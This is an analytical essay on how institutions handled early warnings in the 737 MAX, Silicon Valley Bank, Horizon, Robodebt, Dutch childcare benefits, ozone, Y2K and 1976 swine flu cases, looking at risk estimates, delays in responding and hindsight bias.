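On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to regain control if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. FAA staff had mentioned the MCAS software in a draft of the order but removed the reference. Most pilots first learned that MCAS existed a few days later, when Boeing described it to airlines that had asked for more information.

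On 3 December FAA engineers estimated that, without a fix, there would be 15.4 more fatal crashes and about 2,921 deaths. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of about 30 years, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Under its guideline, the FAA has to issue a safety order if the crash estimate for a fleet is above 0.02, The Columbian reports. This estimate was 770 times that limit, but the FAA had already issued an order, and the guideline did not require it to ground the aircraft.

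A forecast of 15 crashes could seem acceptable because FAA officials were deciding what to do over the next few months. They expected Boeing to have a fix ready by July 2019. The review form, which the U.S. House of Representatives later published, describes the risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines could install the new software.

A rough calculation shows the risk they were accepting. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. By March 2019 there were 387 in service, and a fleet of that size flies about 260 aircraft-years in eight months. The expected number of crashes before the end of July was therefore about 0.03, which means roughly a 3% chance of a crash and an expected loss of about five lives.

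Those figures make the decision easier to defend. Grounding nearly 400 new aircraft for eight months would have been extremely expensive, and regulators do not normally spend that much to save five lives. But the figures depended on the assumption about pilots. If ten crews in 100 would have failed to respond correctly, with everything else unchanged, the chance of a crash before August would have been about 24% and the average loss about 50 lives.

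The FAA had little basis for the 1-in-100 figure. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had reached the same figure in a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied wildly, so he chose a reasonable value based on his own experience. He said the method makes a judgment look like a measurement.

The Lion Air crash should also have made officials doubt the estimate. The MAX had been in service for 17 months, and its growing fleet had done fewer than 340 aircraft-years of flying, so one crash was at least 27 times the estimated rate of one in 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA was in effect assuming that its order would make crashes that much rarer, although the order only reminded pilots of a procedure they were already supposed to know. A single crash is weak evidence of the true rate, but officials should have looked for an explanation for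 such a large difference.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision by saying that pilots were part of the system and the FAA relied on them to do certain things. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". He told investigators he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis. The FAA declined to tell the committee which senior FAA leaders had known about the analysis, so its estimate may never have reached the people who could have grounded the aircraft.

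Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both organisations had followed the established process. If so, the process was at fault, since the outcome depended on a guess about pilots. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered, points out that if the range of uncertainty around an estimate crosses the safety guideline, officials do not know enough to make a clear decision. The panel found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

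The FAA also had options short of grounding the fleet. It could have told pilots about MCAS in its order, required them to practise in a simulator or stopped Boeing from delivering more aircraft. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the crashes. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS. On 1 March an FAA official agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that it met the agency's definition of that level of training.

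Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA did not ground the aircraft immediately because officials wanted more detailed data, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Grounding the fleet at any time between the two crashes would have prevented the 157 deaths. The transport department's inspector general has since recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and reconsider its numerical guidelines, HSToday reports.

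### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank kept much of its customers' money in US government and agency securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value. The bank could avoid the losses by holding the securities until they matured, but if customers withdrew too much money, it would have to sell them early. In March 2023 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the bank failed on 10 March.

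Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. A finding is a formal notice that a bank must correct a weakness, and 12 of the 31 called for immediate attention. The total makes the warning look clearer than it was, because only six findings were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who wanted their money, and one was about interest rates. At least 13 concerned computer systems and data security.

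Supervisors sent Silicon Valley Bank six liquidity findings on 2 November 2021, 16 months before it failed. They criticised its stress tests, its plan for raising cash in an emergency and the way it grouped its deposits. These findings concerned how well the bank managed liquidity risk, which supervisors assessed separately from the cash and securities it held. They had rated its liquidity "strong" every year from 2017 to 2021, and still rated it "satisfactory" in August 2022.

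The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) concluded that the bank's managers had failed to control its risks and that supervisors had not done enough to make them fix the problems quickly. The review's chapter on supervision describes several delays. A new team of supervisors took over in 2021, when the bank passed $100 billion in assets and became subject to closer oversight. That autumn the team considered rating the bank's governance deficient. But the team and its colleagues in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

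Supervisors postponed the rating until they had examined Silicon Valley Bank's governance and risk management. The examination led to three more findings in May 2022, and the downgrade followed in August. The downgrade should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to correct its problems. Several offices had to approve the text, and staff also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the downgrade.

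Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also raised the size threshold for closer oversight, which delayed closer oversight of the bank by at least three years.

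The clearest warning about Silicon Valley Bank came on 1 December 2022, in a memo from the supervisory team to senior officials in San Francisco and Washington. The team identified liquidity as the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the team noted that further withdrawals could force the bank to sell its securities at a loss. Something close to this happened 14 weeks later. But the team had described the risk as a longer-term danger in a possible recession, so senior officials had no obvious reason to act that month.

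The Federal Reserve's review partly blames weaker rules and a less demanding style of supervision. But a witness argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had become distracted from the basic risks that can ruin a bank, and needed to refocus more than they needed new rules. Few of the listed findings concerned the risks that brought the bank down, which gives this argument some support. Both explanations could be true, because supervisors can be too slow and also focus on the wrong things. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended that supervisors consider future risks as well as current financial indicators.

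The harm caused by this delay is much less certain than in the other two cases. In its review, quoted by Fortune (2023), the Federal Reserve accepted that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. A memorandum signed in late 2021 would have given managers more than a year to make changes, but nobody can know whether they would have used that time.

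### Where the warnings stopped

The warnings stopped at different steps between noticing a problem and acting on it.

| Case | Where the warning stopped | A cheap next step | Time from warning to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Officials received it but did not investigate | Check death records and survey workers | 33 years to the first rules, 101 to a ban |
| 737 MAX | Officials accepted that there was a danger but thought it could wait for a software fix | Test more pilots in simulators and tell all of them about MCAS | 100 days from the FAA's estimate to the grounding |
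| Silicon Valley Bank | Supervisors agreed that there was a problem but did not complete any enforcement action | Downgrade the bank in autumn 2021 | None in the 16 months between the liquidity findings and the failure |

The remedy depends on where the response to a warning failed. British officials needed better evidence about asbestos and could have collected it. At Silicon Valley Bank, waiting for more evidence was a large part of the problem, and a rule that automatically escalated unresolved findings might have helped. The warning about the 737 MAX understated the danger, which supports Meyer and Otto's complaint that people who study failures of warning pay too little attention to the quality of the warning.

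Officials in the first two cases also relied on a reassuring claim that nobody had checked. In 1906 the claim was that factories now controlled their dust, and in 2018 that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA could have tested its claim quite quickly in a simulator. If one crew in ten would have failed, a trial with 40 crews would have had less than a 2% chance of producing no failures. Crews in a simulator expect trouble, so they might have done better than on a normal flight, but the trial would still have been more informative than a guess.

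### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Readers of these histories already know how they ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The December 2022 memo about Silicon Valley Bank looks prescient today because the bank failed in much the way the memo described, but officials at the time read it alongside warnings about other banks and other risks.

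A warning can be harder to recognise when it arrives than in hindsight, as an example from the history of asbestos shows. In 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote that "in the light of present knowledge" people had badly missed their chances to prevent asbestos disease. Yet two years earlier, when he was advising Britain's trade union federation, a freelance investigator told it about three asbestosis cases complicated by cancer. Legge suggested that the federation could get rid of the man by paying him a small fee.

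Hindsight can also lead people to judge a decision by its result. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying deserves criticism because officials relied on an untested assumption, and that criticism would be just as valid if the Ethiopian flight had landed safely. If the FAA's estimate was right, there was a 97% chance that no MAX would crash before the fix arrived. Without another crash, Congress would probably never have investigated the same decision.

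Checking what other people concluded from similar evidence at the time helps guard against hindsight. By 1918 American insurers had decided that asbestos work was too dangerous to cover. Nine days before the Ethiopian crash, an FAA official questioned whether it was enough for pilots to read about MCAS. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank considered downgrading it in 2021. None of them knew what would happen later, so it was possible to take the danger more seriously, though this doesn't show that most sensible people would have.

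Another problem is that people choose these cases because they ended badly. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* describes the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* as an attempt to find out why warnings were "so often ignored". A collection with that purpose will naturally be full of ignored warnings that turned out to be right. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), does include a study of false alarms.

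The earlier example of a watchdog examining 10,000 problems shows how misleading such a selection can be. The watchdog issued 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones, and missed 20 of the 100 real dangers. If the institution ignored every warning, a historian who studied only the 100 resulting disasters would find that a warning had preceded 80 of them, and might conclude that the institution should have known. But the historian would never come across the 990 false warnings, or any disaster that a more responsive institution had prevented.

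The three cases can show how warnings go unheeded, but not how often this happens. The other banks had an average of about ten open findings, and most of them did not fail. To learn how dangerous it is to leave 31 findings open, as Silicon Valley Bank did, a researcher would have to follow every bank with a similar number, including those that fixed their problems and those that ignored them and survived.

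## Histories of ignored warnings about automated systems: Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Public bodies in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands used software to help decide who owed them money, and they kept demanding it after people told them the results were wrong. Horizon was an accounting system, Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office used a statistical model to choose which claims to check, so none of the software was general-purpose AI of today's kind. The cases matter for AI because the errors were technical, affected thousands of people separately and were hard for any one victim to prove. Like asbestos and the 737 MAX, these cases are famous because they ended badly.

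### Horizon

From 1999, Post Office branches recorded their sales and cash in Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. The Post Office was therefore deciding whether to look for faults in Horizon that it would have to pay for.

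In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly reported on seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their shortfalls. The Post Office insisted that the system was sound. After pressure from MPs, it hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, which in 2013 found two defects that had affected 76 branches. Second Sight also said it had so far found no system-wide problem, and the Post Office stressed this. The Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015.

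A system can be accurate overall and still provide poor evidence against the people it flags. Suppose that in one year 60 of 12,000 branches have a shortfall because of theft and another 60 show a false one because of a software error. Horizon would be right about 99.5% of branches, but half of the shortfalls that reached investigators would be false. The Post Office needed to know how often a reported shortfall was false, and it could not learn that from a general assurance that the system was robust.

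The courts did little to correct the error. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Only 50 to 60 of the roughly 1,000 people prosecuted escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Many of the convictions rested on Horizon's own figures, yet a conviction rate of about 95% could look like proof that the system was reliable. The public inquiry concluded that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known.

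Subpostmasters had a better chance when they combined their cases. A group of 555 took the Post Office to the High Court, and in December 2019 a judge ruled that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. But each convicted person still had to appeal separately, and by the end of 2023 the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions.

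In the first week of January 2024, more than 10 million people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, an ITV drama about the subpostmasters. Little in it went beyond what the High Court had established four years earlier. Within days of the broadcast, the government promised a law to quash the convictions as a group, and Parliament passed it that May. The law has quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

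The law helped people whom individual appeals would have missed. The Ministry of Justice has written to convicted people to work out whether the law covers them, and 174 have not replied. A lawyer for claimants told MPs that many cannot face such letters after what happened to them. Compensation still depends on individual claims, and 2,434 people had not received all they were due by early 2026. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry found more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

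Public anger did less to secure money for the police. The national investigation they began after the drama had 111 investigators in 2026 but needed 210 to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, divided evenly across the year. A worker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income would be $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Even if she reported everything correctly, the software would calculate $1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits.

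Although a mismatch of this kind is a fair reason to ask questions, Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise. Some debts went back to 2010, so people had to find payslips that were several years old.

In 2014, before Robodebt had harmed anyone, the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law and that the plan would need new legislation. A cabinet committee approved the plan in March 2015 as one of 51 social services proposals. The submission mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the submission.

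By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. News reports described families and young people in despair, and critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. In January 2017 the government paused the scheme to improve recipients' experience of it, but kept the averaging. By the four tests of an intelligent response, the government's response was quick but did not address the cause.

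The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the federal government, also began an inquiry in January. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, met its staff but did not mention the 2014 advice. The department later handed over that advice, along with new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. Officials also falsely told the ombudsman that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions that would have shown otherwise. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and it cleared the other four people.

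In April 2017 the ombudsman reported that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. The royal commission thought the ombudsman's office shared the blame because the office had drafted a passage on legality and left it out of the report. The Canberra Times reports that the commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's defenders a way to deflect criticism.

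A watchdog's approval is weaker evidence that a scheme is lawful if officials can mislead the watchdog. Suppose that half of all suspect schemes are unlawful, and that a watchdog clears 90% of the lawful ones and 10% of the unlawful ones. A scheme it clears then has a 10% chance of being unlawful. If officials mislead the watchdog in half of the unlawful cases, and it always clears the scheme when misled, that chance rises to about 38%. Anyone who relied on the ombudsman's report needed to know whether the ombudsman had seen all the documents or only those that officials had chosen.

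People could also challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal against them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, because leaving advice in draft can keep an unwelcome opinion from having any effect.

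The government finally backed down for legal reasons. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Soon afterwards officials stopped relying on averaging alone, and in November the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid after the government conceded the case. The government later promised refunds. It had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

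Acting on the warnings of early 2017 would have prevented much of the harm from Robodebt. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government noted that most people were targeted after that point, and counted 681,292 reviews in one later version of the scheme. The problem would have been even easier to fix in 2014, when ministers could have asked Parliament to change the law or dropped averaging from the proposal.

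### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest themselves. If a parent had not paid all of her own share, or had made an error such as leaving out a signature, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for 10% of her own share would owe the full €10,000, while a proportionate rule might have required her to repay €1,000.

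Officials repeatedly warned that this approach was harsh, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). In late 2012 they warned the responsible junior finance minister about its effects in one fraud case. He chose a milder approach, but dropped it after the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full repayment. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the share that parents had failed to pay. The junior minister's successor, Eric Wiebes, promised to telephone the social affairs minister if that ministry objected. The ministry objected in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he never made the call.

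Parents who owed money could normally ask for a repayment plan that suited their income. The Dutch tax office refused such plans to people it considered guilty of malice or gross negligence, a label it gave to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check later found the label unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases would have had a 98% chance of including at least eight unjustified labels.

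The best-known warning came from Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the tax office. Her managers had asked her to examine the CAF 11 case, in which the office had stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency. In March 2017 she wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her managers discussed the memo the next day, but the director of benefits said they discussed only how to proceed with it. They decided to keep examining each family's documents, and they asked for more paperwork at meetings with the families' lawyer. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020. Alexandra Van Huffelen (2021), then the junior minister for benefits, said she deeply regretted that nobody had adequately followed it up.

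The National Ombudsman was also slow to investigate. It twice sent the families' lawyer back to the tax office's own complaints department before opening an investigation in November 2016. But its August 2017 report found that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness, and it recommended an apology and compensation.

The government accepted most of the findings but limited its response. It apologised only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the allowance and told anyone who wanted damages to apply individually. Officials assured ministers that the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016, so ministers regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case that was already resolved. When an MP asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, Wiebes replied that there was no evidence of it. Three years later, he told the inquiry that this answer had been idiotic.

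In June 2019, after questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, the tax office reviewed its reasons for suspecting the CAF 11 parents of fraud and found them too weak. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, then wanted to compensate the parents, but the cabinet first asked an outside committee for advice, and the families waited another six months for the money. Parliament's inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By then the government had promised at least €30,000 to each affected family, DutchNews.nl (2021) reports. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation three years later, according to the outlet's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*.

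### The algorithm and the law

The algorithm often blamed for the Dutch scandal was only one part of it. The tax office's model was trained on correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones, which staff then checked by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

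The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, and the repayment rules determined how much an error cost them. Even with a perfectly fair model, a parent with a missing signature could have lost a year's allowance. Proportionate rules would have made the debts much smaller, though a biased model would still have subjected some groups to more checks. The CAF 11 families would have come under suspicion even without a model, because an anti-fraud team was investigating their childminding agency.

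It is harder to say how much of the harshness came from the law itself. The law contained no general exception for hardship, because the cabinet did not adopt a clause that the Council of State had recommended in 2004, and MPs never voted on an amendment to add one. But no law explicitly required the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the tax office to set a lower allowance in each case according to the facts, while calling the strict reading arguable. The office chose the strict reading and won in court. One law professor told the inquiry he was convinced that judges would have accepted a milder approach, but another thought this unlikely once the Council of State had ruled.

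The inquiry emphasised law and management partly because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. It therefore provides stronger evidence about the repayment rules than about how much harm the model did.

The Dutch tax office's algorithms remain in dispute. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom discussed a new investigation by the data protection authority, which found that the tax office had not justified half of the algorithms examined. The office thinks people have exaggerated the finding, because the authority wrote only that it "questions" whether the algorithms comply with privacy law. Such careful wording can make it easier for an institution to delay acting on a regulator's doubts.

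### How long the remedies took

| Case | First documented warning | How officials answered the watchdog | Remedy | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Press reports, May 2009 | Stressed the reassuring part of the investigators' findings, then ended their contract | Law quashing convictions, May 2024 | 15 years |
| Robodebt | Legal advice, 2014 | Misled the ombudsman about that advice | End of debts based only on averaging, November 2019 | About 5 years |
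| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials' advice, late 2012 | Accepted most findings but treated them as one isolated case | Proportionate repayments and first compensation, December 2019 | 7 years |

These lags depend on the start and end dates chosen. The Dutch lag is 15 years if the count starts with the 2004 advice on hardship, and the Horizon lag falls to about ten and a half years if the count stops at the High Court judgment. The table also dates each remedy from when it began, so it leaves out the further years that some victims in Britain and the Netherlands waited for their money.

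Averaging continued for another 31 months after the Australian ombudsman cleared Robodebt. The CAF 11 families waited almost as long for compensation, 28 months, after the Dutch ombudsman condemned their treatment. A critical report can evidently achieve little more than a favourable one if officials can decide how widely its findings apply.

All three public bodies also had a financial reason to doubt the warnings. If the warnings were right, the Post Office would owe money to the people it had accused. The Australian government had introduced Robodebt to save billions of dollars. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup that sum every year by paying fewer incorrect benefits. Admitting a fault would have meant losing income as well as paying for a remedy, so each institution had a higher threshold for acting than society did.

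### What forced action

Court rulings were decisive only in Australia. The Federal Court case threatened the legal basis of every debt that relied on averaging, whereas a tribunal ruling affected only one person. In Britain the High Court established that Horizon was faulty, but each convicted person still had to appeal. Dutch courts prolonged the problem for years by upholding the strict approach. The Council of State changed its position on 23 October 2019, two weeks after ministers had decided to move to proportionate repayments.

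Counting the victims had less effect by itself. The Australian government always knew how many notices it was sending, but it assumed that most of the debts were real. A count of errors would have been more useful, and a sample of case files could have provided one. The number of cases mattered more in the Netherlands, where ministers dismissed CAF 11 as isolated until similar cases came to light in the summer of 2019.

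News stories about victims failed to force action at least twice. Computer Weekly's 2009 report and the Australian coverage at Christmas 2016 both described ordinary people wrongly accused on the basis of computer output, much as the ITV drama did in 2024. The drama reached far more people, which may fully explain the different outcome. But officials in 2009 and 2016 could still deny that the system was at fault, and by 2024 the High Court had made that impossible. The Dutch case followed a different order, because journalists' questions led officials to discover that their own suspicions were unfounded.

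These cases suggest that a story is most likely to prompt action when an authoritative finding has already settled the facts, though three scandals are too few to establish this. We would expect something similar from Kingdon's account of policy windows, since officials in 2024 already recognised the problem and lacked only the political pressure to act on it.

Stories from the people affected are less likely to expose a fault like the one in the Dutch risk model. A subpostmaster could see that her accounts did not balance, and an Australian could compare a debt notice with old payslips. But a parent whom the Dutch model had selected for a check could not tell from her own file that nationality had counted against her. Someone had to examine the model and its data to discover that, and the data protection authority had the legal power to do so.

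## Warnings that were heeded, and warnings that were wrong

Only five of the 34 case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes describe precautionary action. Judging how well institutions respond also requires cases where they acted on a warning, including some where the warning was wrong.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone at that height absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. DuPont, the world's largest producer, pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's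 Money in the Air*, a history of the company's strategy.

Consumers, companies and governments acted against CFCs in spray cans before the science was settled. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and the federal government did the same in 1978, according to University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The science was so uncertain that newspapers read a National Academy of Sciences report in opposite ways. The New York Times wrote that the academy had recommended a curb on aerosols, while the Washington Post ran a headline saying that it opposed a ban, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2012).

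Congress had meanwhile set a low threshold for further action. A 1977 law let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator on ozone, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the agency did not have to prove the substance did so.

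Pressure to act on CFCs then fell. In the early 1980s the academy cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. By the middle of the decade, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in their use in aerosols. Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, but it covered research and monitoring and contained no controls on CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

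That year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not flagged the drop because their software rejected readings so far below model predictions. Chlorine over Antarctica had already tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before it crossed a threshold nobody had expected, so decades without harm had been poor evidence that more chlorine would be safe.

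The cause of this "ozone hole" was still unproven when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Benedick recalls that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and could have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The treaty nevertheless required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Proof came six months after the signing, when an international panel tied CFCs to the Antarctic loss and found smaller losses over the northern hemisphere. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

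Governments had therefore agreed to half the cut before there was proof, and they agreed to the rest afterwards. The treaty made this easier by providing for regular reviews of the evidence by expert panels, and governments later extended its controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

New Statesman credits the ban to public outcry over the ozone hole, while Benedick describes the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to harm. He led the American delegation, so he had reason to emphasise the negotiators' foresight, but the dates support his account of the evidence at the time. Maxwell and Briscoe offer a way to reconcile the two accounts by arguing that the hole prompted political action before scientists could explain it.

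DuPont's interests had also changed. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and in 1986 the company's own scientists concluded that growing production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and DuPont had the expertise to make them. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. It also wanted the same limits to apply to its European competitors, because US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result of the American aerosol ban. The company came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. DuPont's self-interest helps explain the treaty, but not the aerosol ban, which the company had fought.

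### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a program calculating the age of a loan made in 1995 would subtract 95 from 0 and get minus 95 years instead of 5. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing such code. Estimates of the worldwide cost run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but they are rough, partly because many organisations also replaced old equipment that they would soon have replaced anyway. There were few serious failures when 2000 arrived.

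Schubert treats the Year 2000 computer bug as a disaster that people prevented, while others think much of the money was wasted. There were few serious failures, but we would expect that both if the repairs worked and if the danger was exaggerated. A better test is to look at countries that prepared late and spent much less, such as Italy and Russia. They also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers.

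Both sides may be partly right, because the value of a repair varied greatly. Fixing a bank's central records was probably worth far more than checking every office machine. For minor systems, it might have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

The year 2000 problem was an unusually easy warning to act on. Engineers could set a test computer's clock forward and see whether a program failed, so nobody had to take the danger on trust. Everyone also knew the deadline, and an organisation that neglected its repairs would bear much of the loss itself.

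### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that caused the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed 40 to 50 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. One theory held that epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. But that theory rested on only two intervals, between the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

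Officials had little time. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They would normally slaughter the roosters at this point, and then could not restart production for several months. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The committee never properly discussed this. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once an epidemic had begun.

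Sencer and Millar (2006) write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause temporary paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) identified 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977. Almost half of them, 532, had recently received the vaccine, compared with less than a quarter of the population. The study estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. Counts of the deaths range from 25 in *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* to more than 30 in History News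 Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*.

The danger was not real, but that does not make the decision unreasonable. Based on Hansen and Tickner's figures, the campaign cost about $224 million, nearly half of it because of lawsuits. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have halved the economic loss from a similar pandemic, it was worth its cost as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 11%. If it could have halved the deaths, it would have been expected to prevent more deaths than it caused at any probability above about 0.2%. Given what scientists then believed about new strains, it was reasonable to think the probability was higher.

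Starting the injections that autumn is harder to defend. Health workers had found no cases in the communities around Fort Dix. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result was consistent with the lack of spread. Storing the vaccine would have left officials free to vaccinate later or not at all. Sencer's objection to storage was serious, though, because at the campaign's actual pace of 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about ten months.

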